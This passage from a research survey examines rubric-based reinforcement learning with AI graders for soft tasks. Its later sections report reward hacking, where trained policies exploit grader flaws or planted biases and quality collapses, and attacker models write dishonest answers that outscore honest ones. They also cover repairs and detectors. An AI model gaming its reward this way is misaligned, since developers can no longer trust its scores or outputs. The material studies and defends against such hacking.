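Mei and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on only 1,000 questions. When GPT-5 wrote the training rubrics, the model scored 73.7 on ResearchQA, a benchmark of research questions, 3.8 points above the best earlier system they tested. On DeepResearchBench, which tests long reports, it scored 43.0, a lead of 3.2 points. Both benchmarks reward reports for covering what a good answer should include. GPT-5's rubrics were long checklists of about 24 five-word criteria, so they may have suited these tests particularly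 well.

Gains on multiple-choice tests are more convincing evidence about facts and reasoning, because answers are marked against a key. In one variant, the policy wrote the rubrics for its own further training and reached 78.0 on MMLU-Pro after three rounds, 3.7 points above the best earlier system. But its average over all six benchmarks barely changed, from 60.8 after the first round to 60.2 after the second and 61.2 after the third. According to 机器之心, further rounds can increase the reward while real performance collapses.

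Research plans are a harder case, because nobody can look up whether an untried plan will work. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by using research that has already been done. A language model reads a published paper and extracts its goal, along with a rubric for judging plans to reach that goal. The policy sees only the goal and writes a plan. A copy of the policy from before this training then grades the plan with the rubric. The grader is no more capable than the policy was at the start, but its rubric draws on the work of researchers who had already worked out what the problem requires.

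The same hindsight is the method's weakness, because a rubric from a published paper favours plans that resemble what its authors did. A better plan could lose points for leaving out steps that only the authors' approach needed. The method can teach a model to anticipate the requirements of competent research, but it gives little reward for ideas that are new to the field.

### What human readers preferred

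Three of these projects asked people to compare the trained model's work with the untrained model's.

| Work and source | Judges | Preference for the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Short stories, Motwani and colleagues | Three professionals with experience of creative writing, 500 pairs each | 70.5% of comparisons |
| Paper sections, Li and colleagues | The study's authors, on their own papers | 16 to 2 |
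| Story continuations, Li and colleagues | The study's authors | 19 to 1 |
| Research plans, Goel and colleagues | Machine-learning experts | 70% of research goals |

The short-story test is the strongest. The judges were native English speakers who didn't know which model had written which story, and they showed no significant preference for longer stories. They agreed on 77% to 85% of the pairs, somewhat more often than the contractors who ranked answers for InstructGPT. Readers' tastes evidently overlap enough for training to improve stories, at least those from a small model with plenty of room to improve.

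The judges also found the trained model's stories more interesting and original in 66.1% of pairs and more coherent in 61.5%, so neither gain came at the expense of the other. Because the judges were choosing between two stories by small models, these results don't show that either story was original by the standards of human fiction.

A sample story shows the difference. The prompt asked for a chapter about a diplomat on a distant colony, where the locals dress lightly and stare at the visitor's cloak. The trained model invented three distinct peoples and named the diplomat, which makes its version more vivid than the untrained model's. But it leaves out the cloak, and its characters trade maxims such as "Understanding is not a bridge. It is a mirror." It also ends by stating the story's moral, although the training rubric had a criterion against this.

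Meta's check is much weaker evidence. The researchers made all 38 judgements themselves, 18 of them on sections of their own papers. Chance is a minor concern, because a coin would produce 16 or more wins out of 18 less than once in a thousand tries. The larger problem is that the researchers knew which faults their rubrics targeted, so even in blind comparisons they could have recognized the untrained model by those faults and marked it down for them. They also didn't compare the trained model's sections with the human originals or with stronger models' work. When Meta first published the results in September 2026, Jason Weston, one of the researchers, wrote on X that "we've solved the AI slop problem (!)", as Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) reports. The evidence supports only the claim that the researchers preferred their trained model's writing to that of the model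 they started from.

The experts who judged the research plans had the right expertise and spent 225 hours on the study. They also approved 84% of the automatically extracted rubrics. But they judged the plans only by reading them. An expert reading a plan can see that it lacks a control group or ignores a constraint, but often can't tell whether its central idea would work. The 70% result is good evidence that the plans became more complete and sensible, but weak evidence that they would lead to better research.

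Taste, the hardest quality to define, therefore has the best support from independent human readers. For facts, the best evidence comes from answer keys, which are a fair substitute for human judges when a question has one right answer. The evidence on coverage is the least reassuring, because checklist scores rise readily but the checklists may not match what readers want. Meta's authors preferred the sections that covered less, because the untrained model crammed the whole paper into each one.

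None of these methods has been tested much on originality in research. An experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that current systems need help choosing a question. They asked an AI agent to design a difficult test for other AI agents. Working alone, it produced one on which Claude Opus 5 scored 98.0. When a researcher specified in detail what to measure and supplied source material, the scores on two such tests fell to 65.9 and 84.4. The experiment included only one unaided run and no rubric training, so it shows what such training would have to improve but not whether it can.

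*Into the Unknown* (2026) describes a test in which scientists read three anonymous follow-ups to one of their own papers, each by a different AI agent, and say whether any comes near the original in quality or impact. Their answers are also compared with judgements made using rubrics written beforehand. Running this test on a model before and after rubric training would measure scientific taste more directly than any benchmark above, though the scientists could only predict a follow-up's impact.

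## Whether graders can be repaired as fast as models exploit them

Rubric training stops improving answers once the policy learns to exploit the grader or the rubric. Both can be repaired, so much of the dispute between optimists and sceptics is about whether developers can make repairs as fast as models find new exploits. If a repair lasts for a thousand training steps, developers can handle reward hacking through routine maintenance, but a repair that lasts for 20 steps hardly helps.

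The right repair also depends on the fault. A more accurate grader can correct undeserved marks, but if the rubric leaves out something that matters, someone has to change the rubric.

### Which flaw a policy finds first

A policy can exploit a flaw only if it sometimes writes the kind of answer that triggers it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, therefore rank flaws by exposure, which is the number of undeserved rewards a pattern should earn at the start of training:

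exposure = (answers per step) × (share of answers with the pattern) × (share of those the grader accepts)

Suppose a policy writes 256 answers per step, and 4% of them contain a pattern that the grader wrongly accepts 60% of the time. The policy then gets about six undeserved rewards per step from that pattern. It gets less than one from a second pattern that the grader wrongly accepts 90% of the time but that appears in only 0.3% of answers. The first pattern is more urgent to fix, although a test of the grader alone would rank the second one higher.

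The researchers tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model learning mathematics, with seven language models as graders. They studied 14 kinds of empty or degenerate answer. Only 19 of the Qwen model's 174,760 answers were of these kinds, so before reinforcement learning they fine-tuned it on examples that included each kind at a randomly assigned rate.

The policy exploited a flaw in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first flaw it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. The grader's acceptance rate alone predicted that flaw in six of the 12 runs, and the policy's own habits alone predicted it in two.

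Planted patterns made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, far more than a developer would normally have. But exposure also identified the first flaw in all six further runs, where two patterns made up only 3% to 3.8% of the examples. When Lyu and colleagues planted no patterns, the policy did not exploit any flaws in 300 steps.

Models exploited the graders only on hard problems. The vulnerable graders initially accepted about a fifth of the answers to these problems, so GRPO gave each accepted answer an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. On easy problems they accepted nearly two-thirds, and the advantage was only 0.7 to 0.8. Each undeserved reward therefore has less effect on a policy that often answers correctly.

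Measuring exposure took only 4,000 sample answers, about 5% of what one training run produces. But a developer has to know which patterns to look for. That is feasible for empty answers and much harder for medical advice, where the weak grader in the Scale AI study mostly credited answers that came close to meeting a criterion. Such near misses are common from the start without anyone planting them, so by the same logic their exposure should be high.

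### Weaknesses that come with good answers

Exposure describes the starting policy, but training can make a pattern more common before the policy exploits it. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied this by giving a rubric grader a known weakness. Their reward was an ordinary rubric score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever the answer had a chosen feature, such as particular words, a set format, a blessing or praise for itself. Because they recorded the two parts separately, they could see when the policy began to gain the bonus at the expense of the rubric score.

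A 4-billion-parameter policy exploited the feature in six of eight settings, after 68 to 478 steps. The timing depended on whether the feature tended to appear in good answers. Wang and colleagues measured this over the first 60 steps with an odds ratio, which is above 1 if the feature is more common in good answers than in bad ones. The three features that the policy exploited within 120 steps had odds ratios of 0.91 to 1.09, while the two that took more than 450 steps had ratios of 0.53 and 0.57.

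Six runs is a small sample, but the explanation is plausible. Training reinforces whatever good answers contain, including features that don't make them good. If this is right, the grader weaknesses that a policy exploits first are also hard to repair, because penalizing the feature would penalize good answers too. In medicine, safety disclaimers are probably one such feature.

The damage could exceed the gains from training. On HealthBench, the policy scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a planted weakness, and 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise.

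### Training the grader on its mistakes

The most direct repair is to collect bad answers that fool the grader and train it to reject them. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, this cut the average number of bad answers that the grader accepted during a training run from 655 to 42. It also prevented all eight collapses that had occurred without the repair. When the researchers searched the repaired graders for new weaknesses, they found patterns that the graders still accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

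Karpathy predicted that a repaired grader would still have endless adversarial examples, and this result partly supports him. But the policies didn't collapse, presumably because they rarely wrote the remaining adversarial patterns. A search aimed at the grader can find flaws that policies almost never encounter in training.

In another repair, researchers cut answers short, labelled the fragments as wrong, and trained the grader on them. The share of stock openings and lone symbols it accepted as correct fell to 0.1%, but nobody has tested that grader in reinforcement learning.

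Some graders hardly need this repair. Lyu and colleagues found that xVerify, a model with half a billion parameters built to check answers, accepted each of the 14 patterns on at most 0.4% of problems. A general-purpose Qwen model with 35 billion parameters accepted one pattern on 85% of problems but almost never accepted the others. A later Qwen model with 27 billion parameters accepted each pattern on at most 1.5%. Developers can evidently remove crude flaws, and a grader's size is a poor predictor of whether it has them.

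Removing a grader's errors doesn't necessarily produce a much better policy. Gupta and Joshi report that xVerify is far more accurate than a standard rule-based checker, but using it as the reward improved results by only 0.8 points. These graders also had a reference answer to compare with, which most soft tasks lack. Training a grader to reject near misses on a rubric would take many judgements that someone had checked.

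### Dropping criteria at random

A developer can also leave the grader unchanged and make its flaws harder to exploit consistently. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random 30% to 50% of a rubric's criteria from the reward at each step. It scores all answers to the same question on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare them. The grader still marks the full rubric in one call, so the method needs no extra calls.

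On average, dropout only rescales the advantages, and GRPO then removes that rescaling. But dropout also adds noise, which is greatest for answers that depend on one criterion. Suppose two answers score 5 points above their group's average, one because of a single 5-point criterion and the other because of five 1-point criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of counting, both leads average 2.5 points, but the standard deviation is 2.5 points for the first and 1.1 for the second. An answer that is better in many ways therefore gets a steadier reward than one that relies on a single trick.

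The researchers trained 8-billion-parameter policies with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored their answers on a different benchmark.

| Field | Criteria dropped | Best score during training | Average score, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | none | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Medicine | about 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 |
| Medicine | about 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| Science | none | 67.5 | 50.4 |
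| Science | about 30% | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| Science | about 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. With half the criteria dropped, the science policy lost 16.4 points from its peak by step 600, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. This fits the explanation above, because random noise averages out over many steps, so a trick that usually raises the reward will still spread. Dropping 60% of the criteria gave a slightly worse medical result than dropping none.

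Randomly dropping criteria works less well when some of them repeat each other. If two criteria both reward good organization, dropping each independently half the time removes both only a quarter of the time. Dropping similar criteria together removes both half the time, and this version did better in both fields and at every model size. Giving extra weight to the criteria on which answers differed most lowered the medical score late in training to 27.0, possibly because it concentrated the reward on the criteria the policy was already exploiting.

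Stopping training in time helped more than dropout did in these runs. The medical policy trained without dropout reached 31.2 around step 240, better than either dropout policy's late average. A developer who pays for occasional checks by a strong grader can keep the best version of the policy. Claude cost 20 times as much per token as the training grader, so a developer could afford to use it every 20 steps but not on every answer.

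Neither repair adds a criterion that the rubric is missing. Claude also graded with rubrics, so the gains show that the policy met the listed criteria more genuinely, but they don't show that readers would prefer its answers.

### Attacking the rubric before training

To repair a rubric, someone has to notice what it omits. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, have language models look for omissions before training begins:

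1. An attacker writes a deliberately bad answer that meets every criterion.
2. A separate judge confirms that the answer has a serious fault.
3. A repairer changes the rubric so that the answer loses marks.
4. A reviewer checks that the new rubric catches the fault without losing valid criteria.

The loop runs up to seven times. In one of the paper's examples, a rubric for a question about France's capital checks only that the answer names Paris. An answer that names Paris but places it in Asia passes, so the repaired rubric also checks the location.

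On nine test sets of paired answers, rubrics that a model wrote in one go scored the better answer higher 70.1% of the time, and repaired rubrics did so 77.1% of the time. The rubrics hardly grew during repair, so the gain came from better criteria. Accuracy reached only 71.7% when the attacker described a possible fault instead of writing out a bad answer.

The strongest competing method in these tests, from *Chasing the Tail* (2026), scored 74.0%. It refines rubrics to separate excellent answers from good ones, which is sensible for long runs because a policy learns nothing from a group of answers that all get full marks.

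The researchers also trained three small policies with each kind of rubric. The table gives their length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general instruction following.

| Rubrics used in training | Qwen2.5, 3 billion | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Qwen3, 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rubric training | 15.6% | 28.9% | 40.0% |
| Written in one go | 18.2% | 30.2% | 41.7% |
| *Chasing the Tail* | 22.8% | 31.9% | 41.9% |
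| *Rubric Armor* | 24.3% | 33.6% | 42.4% |

The correction for length makes padding an unlikely explanation for these gains. But repaired rubrics beat rubrics written in one go by only 0.7 points on the policy that started out strongest. The paper also doesn't track hacking during training, so its evidence about hacking is indirect.

Attacking a rubric takes several rounds of model calls for each question, all before training. The method can catch only faults that its judge detects. For instance, it wouldn't remove a bias towards long answers if the judge had the same bias.

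### Rewriting the rubric during training

A developer can repair the rubric during training by using the policy's own answers. Yang, Zhang and colleagues mention *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) among methods that refine criteria by comparing answers. They object that such methods use whatever answers are available, not answers written to exploit the rubric. This objection is weaker during training, when the policy may already be writing such answers itself.

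*DR Tulu* makes this kind of repair by adding criteria against new ways of cheating. Meta's second set of rubrics for paper sections is better evidence that rewriting helps, because it also raised the score on rubrics that weren't used in training.

Blocking one trick at a time can be much less effective. Lyu and colleagues repeated four of their runs with a rule that rejected one pattern. In two of them, the rule blocked the pattern the grader accepted most often, but the policy had been exploiting a different flaw and did so again. In the other two, the rule blocked the flaw the policy had exploited first, and the policy exploited another one only 10 and 20 steps later than in the original runs.

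The grader in these runs had 14 planted flaws, so the policy always had another one to exploit. With fewer flaws, each repair might prevent exploitation for much longer. Still, the disappearance of one exploit doesn't prove that the policy has gone back to doing the task as intended.

### Access to the evidence

A rubric writer with access to the source material should make fewer mistakes. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ImpossibleRubrics*, tested this on questions that couldn't be answered from the source documents. Eleven models wrote rubrics for these questions, with access to all the relevant documents. An attacker, Claude Opus 5, then tried to write dishonest answers that would score at least as well as honest ones.

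In one case, the question required the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents COVID-19. The documents reported no prevention trials, so an honest answer had to explain that they gave no such figure. But one criterion in the rubric gave full marks for "0.0%", as if a lack of evidence were evidence of no effect. The attacker's answer scored 100 and the honest one scored 36.

The attacker succeeded on 8% to 26% of 150 questions, depending on which model wrote the rubric. Rubrics from the strongest models were generally harder to exploit, which supports the optimists. On 45 especially difficult questions, success rates ranged from 36% to 98%. Adding an instruction to reward faithful use of the evidence lowered the rates for three of the models, but only to between 22% and 49%.

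By contrast, the attacker never succeeded on those 45 questions when the rubric followed a checked list of what the documents did and didn't support. That result partly follows from the setup, since the same list was also used to determine which answers were dishonest. Still, it suggests that much of the weakness lay in how the models turned the evidence into criteria. A more careful grader applying the ivermectin rubric would have given the same wrong score, because the error was in the rubric.

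The percentages are uncertain. Qin and colleagues got attacker success rates of 33%, 67% and 76% on the same rubrics, answers and scores when they changed only the model that checked for dishonesty. The attacker could also read the rubric, whereas a policy in training receives only its scores and must find weaknesses by trial and error. The researchers didn't train a policy, so their results show how exploitable the rubrics are but not how quickly a policy would learn to exploit them.

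### Why more graders add few opinions

Using several graders to catch one another's mistakes works well if they make different mistakes. But in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) found that nine models from seven families mostly made the same mistakes when judging how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one contradicts the other. Kohli counted a verdict as a mistake if it differed from the majority of 100 people.

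The number of independent votes that a panel is worth depends on its size, k, and on the average correlation between its members' errors, φ:

independent votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

On the main dataset, the correlation between graders (φ) was 0.391, so the nine graders were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Even an unlimited number of equally correlated graders would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single grader. Independent graders with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%.

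When all nine graders agreed, they were still wrong about 9% of the time. Better ways of combining their votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent graders. Some of these errors may be defensible readings, since Kohli deliberately included sentences on which people disagreed. But the panel was also worth only about two independent votes on RewardBench, where graders choose the better of two answers.

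*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result for ten open models, which together were equivalent to 3.5 independent graders. Graders that differed only in their random training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Training several copies of one grader is therefore a poor way to get independent grades.

Correlation between graders also weakens some of the evidence about rubric training. If the three models on the Scale AI study's reference panel were as correlated as Kohli's, they counted as about 1.7 independent votes. Correlation on fixed answers may understate the problem, because a policy trained to score well with one grader could learn whatever scores well with the others too. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, a policy got high scores it didn't deserve from both its training grader and its reference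 grader, which suggests this can happen.

### How long a repair lasts

The experiments differ widely in how soon exploitation appeared. Their steps aren't directly comparable, because they used different numbers of answers per step.

| Experiment | What the policy exploited | When it showed |
|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues | Another planted flaw, after a rule blocked the first | 10 to 20 steps later than before |
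| Wang and colleagues | A planted preference in a rubric grader | After 68 to 478 steps |
| Motwani and colleagues | A single criterion for stories | Story quality peaked at about step 100 |
| *Rubric Dropout*, without dropout | A weak grader of medical rubrics | Quality peaked at about step 240 |

In every case but the first, a model could rewrite the criteria in time, and in some cases a person could too. But the repair has to begin before the exploit becomes habitual. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that alternated a flawed checker with a perfect one. Using the perfect checker every 10 steps was enough to get a stalled policy learning again, but preventing collapse required using it every two steps. Even then, the policy kept producing the pattern that triggered the flaw.

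Detecting exploits may therefore limit the pace of repair more than rewriting graders does. Wang and colleagues built an AI agent that reads training logs of prompts, answers and scores. According to Gupta and Joshi, it flagged all six runs in which the model being trained exploited a planted weakness, though those weaknesses were fairly conspicuous. Another detector that Gupta and Joshi review scored only 0 to 0.4 out of 1 on cheating by coding agents when the trick lay in the meaning of the work.

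*Variation in Verification* suggests that graders without reference answers miss more errors as the policy gets stronger, though Gupta and Joshi note that nobody has measured this effect directly during reinforcement learning. If it happens there, a developer would have to keep improving the grader even if the policy never learned to exploit it.

There is also no evidence from long runs. Motwani and colleagues regularly changed the criteria during their story training, but that training was far shorter than DeepSeek's training on mathematics, where a program checked the answers the same way throughout.

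## What frontier developers report about general-purpose graders

The companies that build the largest models have probably done the long training runs that published research lacks, and several report using language models to grade soft tasks. Their reports are useful here if they show that training improved performance on soft tasks and not just mathematics, and that the grader caused the improvement. To show that the grader caused it, a developer has to train the same model with and without the grader and compare the results.

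The strongest evidence comes from reports that describe a method and include ablations, which remove one part of a system to see what it contributed. Method descriptions without ablations are weaker evidence, followed by companies' statements about their results, and then press reports based on unnamed sources. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have published a fair amount about their graders, while most public information about OpenAI's graders comes from statements and press reports.

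### A grader that writes its own criteria

*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepSeek-GRM, a grader with 27 billion parameters that DeepSeek built to handle any kind of question. It is a generative reward model, meaning it writes an assessment before giving a score. It reads a question and one or more answers, writes down the principles that matter for that question, critiques the answers, and scores each from 1 to 10.

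Principles helped only when they were good. On a set of difficult chat questions, GPT-4o picked the better answer 76.1% of the time without principles and 75.9% of the time with principles it wrote itself. It reached 77.8% with principles that had already led to the right verdict on the same question. This last figure overstates the benefit, because the researchers used the right answers to choose the principles.

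They therefore trained the grader to write better principles. The grader earned a reward of 1 if it gave the highest score to the answer marked as best in the training data, and −1 otherwise. As in *Writing-Zero*, these marks come from recorded preferences.

The grader writes different principles each time, so the researchers had it assess the same answers repeatedly and added up the scores. Suppose one answer scores 7, 6 and 8 in three assessments and another scores 7, 6 and 7. The answers tie in two assessments, but their totals, 21 and 20, differ. Such differences are useful for GRPO, which provides no training signal when all the answers in a group score the same. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which assessments were sound, so that they could count only the half it rated higher.

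| Assessments | Which ones counted | Average score on four grading benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | all | 67.9 |
| 8 | all | 70.6 |
| 8 | better half | 72.0 |
| 32 | all | 71.0 |
| 32 | better half | 72.8 |

Going from eight assessments to 32 added only 0.4 points when every assessment counted. Discarding the weaker assessments helped more than collecting extra ones. More assessments remove random mistakes, so most of the remaining mistakes were probably ones the grader makes consistently. Kohli found the same limit in panels of different models.

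The ablations support the optimists' claim that explicit criteria improve grading. Without the principles, the average with eight assessments fell from 70.6 to 68.0. Repeated grading also made up for smaller size on one benchmark, where 32 assessments by the 27-billion-parameter grader were about as accurate as one by the 671-billion-parameter version.

But the grader was relatively weak at recognizing verifiably correct answers. On a benchmark that tests this, it scored 59.8, or 63.2 with the best voting method, while an ordinary reward model of the same size scored 66.7.

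These ablations are the most thorough published by any developer discussed here, but they all measure grading on fixed sets of answers. The researchers did not use DeepSeek-GRM to train a policy and left that to future work. In their study of cheap graders, Plesner and colleagues found that accuracy on fixed answers was a poor guide to how well a grader worked in training.

### A second grader that checks the first

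DeepSeek trained a policy against a model grader on mathematical proofs. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained to produce correct final answers often accepted proofs with obvious flaws, so they weren't much better at checking proofs than at writing them. This is a problem for the optimists' first premise, because DeepSeek had to train a grader to create a gap between the two abilities.

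They collected 17,503 contest problems and had a model write proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of these, giving 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal error. The grader learned to list a proof's faults and then give a score. If its output had the right format, its reward was

reward = 1 − |grader's score − mathematician's score|

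Under this reward, a grader that correctly guesses that a proof deserves 0 gets full marks even if it invents the faults it lists. To fix this, the researchers added a second grader, which they called a meta-verifier, to check whether the listed faults exist and justify the score. They trained it on mathematicians' ratings of the first grader's assessments. They then multiplied the first grader's reward by the second grader's rating, so the first grader earns less when it invents faults.

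The average rating of the assessments rose from 0.85 to 0.96. The second grader gave those ratings, so part of the rise may show only that the first grader learned to produce assessments that the second rates highly. The first grader's scores did not become more accurate, so the second grader did not directly improve the reward for proofs. Instead, it made the list of faults more trustworthy, and the policy could use that list to revise its work.

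The policy learned to write a proof and then assess it. Its reward, again if the format was right, was

R = 0.76 × (proof's score) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the policy's own score) × (quality of its assessment)

The table shows what this gives when both graders judge correctly.

| Proof | Policy's assessment of it | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | complete | 1.00 |
| Minor errors | identifies them | 0.62 |
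| Minor errors | complete | 0.38 to 0.50 |
| Fatal error | identifies it | 0.24 |
| Fatal error | complete | 0 |

The policy earns a higher reward for admitting an error than for hiding it, and a higher one still for correcting it. But the formula compares the policy's score with the grader's score, not with whether the proof is correct. If the grader misses a fatal error, a policy that also rates the proof as complete can get the full reward of 1. The policy may well miss the same errors as the grader, since each round of training started the policy from a copy of the grader.

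*DeepSeekMath-V2* also describes a well-developed method for keeping a grader up to date. As the policy improved, its errors became harder to find, so the grader needed new labelled examples. The grader assessed each new proof many times, and the second grader checked every assessment that reported a fault. A proof received the lowest score any assessment gave it, if the second grader confirmed enough of the assessments with that score. If the graders found no valid fault, the proof received a 1. The researchers discarded unclear cases or sent them to mathematicians.

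Repeated checking works because a grader that detects an error in only one check out of five has a 97% chance of detecting it at least once in 16 independent checks. It doesn't help with errors the grader never detects. In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels replaced human ones entirely. The researchers report that these labels agreed well with experts' judgments, but they don't say how closely.

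Mathematicians marked the final results. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American contest for undergraduates in which the best human score was 90. These scores depend on heavy computing during the test as well as on training. The model started with 64 proofs per problem, assessed each one 64 times, and revised the best for up to 16 rounds.

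The model's proofs of the problems it fully solved passed all 64 assessments. On the others, it typically found real faults in its own work. This is good evidence against the strong version of the sceptics' view, because the grader was still useful on proofs by a policy that had trained against it, and people did the final marking. It is much weaker evidence about soft tasks, since mathematicians agree on what makes a proof correct. The experiments also don't include a policy trained without the second grader, or one trained only on final answers for the same length of time, so it isn't clear how much either grader contributed.

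### Grading by the policy itself

DeepSeek applied the idea to its main models in V4, which it released in April 2026. The larger of the two V4 models has 1.6 trillion parameters. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the company stopped using reward models that output only a number. For hard-to-verify tasks, it now prepares training data with rubrics, and the policy itself acts as the generative reward model. Training improves both the policy's writing and its grading. DeepSeek claims that this makes the scoring very robust and improves performance with few human labels.

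This goes further than the method of Motwani and colleagues, who used a frozen copy of the policy as the grader. Optimists hope the grader will improve along with the policy, so that developers don't have to replace it. But the two then share blind spots, and training could raise the reward by making the grader more lenient. The best protection is to train the policy's grading against human verdicts, as DeepSeek did in 2025. The company presumably still does this, but its account of the method doesn't specify the reward for good grading.

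The account also gives no figures for what the new grader contributed, and later training steps would make its contribution hard to isolate in the finished model. DeepSeek first trained more than ten specialist models in fields such as mathematics, coding and instruction following, then trained a single model to match their outputs. If V4 writes well, the cause could be the grader, the data, the specialists or a much larger base model.

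Moonshot described a similar system nine months earlier in *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025). K2 has about a trillion parameters and grades its own answers to soft tasks. Kimi, Moonshot's website for the model, gives writing a research report as an example. The method has three parts:

1. Before reinforcement learning, K2 learns to judge answers from collections of human and other preferences.
2. On soft tasks, it writes several answers and ranks them by comparing pairs against rubrics.
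3. On checkable tasks, a program marks its answers, and Moonshot uses the results to keep improving K2 as a judge.

Some of the rubrics describe the kind of assistant Moonshot wants, and staff write others for particular instructions. A third set is meant to prevent reward hacking and, according to a DigitalOcean tutorial, includes a ban on opening with praise. K2 must apply some rubrics but can weigh the rest against its own judgement. That could help when a rubric omits something important, but it also gives K2's biases more influence.

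The third part depends on the untested assumption that a model that gets better at recognizing correct mathematics also gets better at judging essays. This is Amodei's argument about abilities carrying over, applied to graders. DeepSeek's benchmarks give some reason for doubt, since reward models that were good at recognizing verifiably correct answers often did badly on other benchmarks. But those models didn't use Moonshot's method, so their results don't show that it fails.

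Several other features address problems that smaller experiments found:

- Moonshot sets a length limit for each type of task and penalizes answers that exceed it. In the Scale AI study, rubric training nearly tripled the length of answers.
- K2's training formula subtracts the group's average reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so it doesn't magnify trivial differences between scores as GRPO does.
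- A separate check looks for answers that claim to have followed an instruction but haven't.
- Another grader looks for factual claims that the supplied documents don't support.

The last of these fits the third view, because it makes one part of a soft task checkable against an outside source.

K2 won 85.0% of its comparisons in the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, while Claude Opus 4 won 68.5% and an earlier DeepSeek model won 59.3%. But language models judge that benchmark, and the much smaller policy that Liu, Yu and colleagues trained also did well on it after learning to fool model graders. Votes by people are better evidence, and in July 2025 K2 ranked fifth overall and first among open models on LMSYS Arena, where users compare answers without knowing which models wrote them.

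Both results compare K2 with other companies' models, so neither isolates the effect of self-critique. Moonshot claims that its method brought broad improvements, including in creative writing, but reports no results for a version of K2 trained without it.

Other developers have disclosed less. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) lists Zhipu's GLM-5 and Alibaba's Qwen3 among the models whose developers use criteria resembling rubrics, and notes that developers often document such practices only partly. Zhipu's criteria for GLM-5 in chat and role-playing include soft qualities such as creativity, expressiveness and consistency over a long conversation.

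However, developers sometimes use rubrics to prepare training data rather than as a reward. Zhipu uses its criteria for data, and Moonshot also had a model grader apply rubrics to simulated examples of tool use so that K2 could learn by imitating the best ones. A model that imitates selected examples has much less opportunity to find a grader's flaws than one that gets a score for every attempt over thousands of steps. Success with imitation is therefore weak evidence that rubrics work as a reward.

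### OpenAI and the "universal verifier"

OpenAI published an early experiment on training against a model grader in 2024. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues trained a small model to judge solutions to school mathematics problems and a larger model to write solutions that the small one would accept. The larger model sometimes had to write correct solutions and sometimes convincing wrong ones. Retraining the small model on both kinds made it harder to fool, and people with limited time also found the correct solutions easier to check.

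The method resembles the repairs in the previous section, since one model searches for the grader's weaknesses and another learns from them. But it needs an answer key to determine which solutions are wrong. Essays have no answer key, so the experiment doesn't show how to train a grader for them.

Press reports in summer 2025 offered an explanation of the new techniques behind OpenAI's Olympiad result. Shortly before GPT-5's release, The Decoder reported that OpenAI was relying increasingly on reinforcement learning, especially on a "universal verifier" that automatically rates the quality of a model's answers. In *Inside OpenAI's Rocky Path to GPT-5*, Palazzolo and Woo described difficulties in developing the model and reported that researchers expected advances in reinforcement learning to help.

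The name suggests a grader that works on any task, but it could refer to a single model with good tools or to a collection of graders for different fields. Second-hand accounts described a grader that consults sources. Such a grader would be most useful on factual questions, where sources can settle a dispute, and would have less of an advantage in judging a story.

OpenAI's documents about GPT-5 neither confirm nor rule out the reports. The launch post, *Introducing GPT‑5* (OpenAI, 2025), lists writing and health alongside mathematics and coding as areas of state-of-the-art performance. In the model's system card, OpenAI writes that its reasoning models learn to reason through reinforcement learning, and it uses the same wording for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. That description would fit whether OpenAI used a universal verifier or trained only on checkable tasks.

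Such general wording isn't evidence that OpenAI doesn't use model graders either. DeepSeek (2026), for example, describes this stage of training in its V4 model card as learning from question-and-answer pairs and doesn't mention graders there, although its technical report does.

OpenAI has offered model graders to customers through its reinforcement fine-tuning service, which it opened more widely in 2025. The service let developers train a reasoning model on their own tasks and choose how to grade the answers. One option was a language model that followed the developer's written instructions. This shows that OpenAI thought model graders were useful enough to sell, but it doesn't show that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with them or that they worked equally well on every task.

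OpenAI has confirmed that it had new techniques, that it applied them to Olympiad proofs, and that customers could train models with model graders. It doesn't appear to have confirmed that the universal verifier existed as the press described it, produced the Olympiad result, or improved GPT-5's writing.

Further results in mathematics would not settle whether OpenAI's graders work on soft tasks. If one of its models wrote new proofs in Lean, a program could confirm them. The proofs would then be strong evidence of mathematical ability but weak evidence about the graders, because a program could also have supplied the reward during training. Proofs in ordinary language would be more relevant. If mathematicians found that most of them were correct, the model could probably reason soundly where no program checks its work, though this ability could have carried over from training on checkable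 tasks.

### What adoption by developers shows

Each of these claims lacks something different.

| Claim | Kind of evidence | Tasks | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
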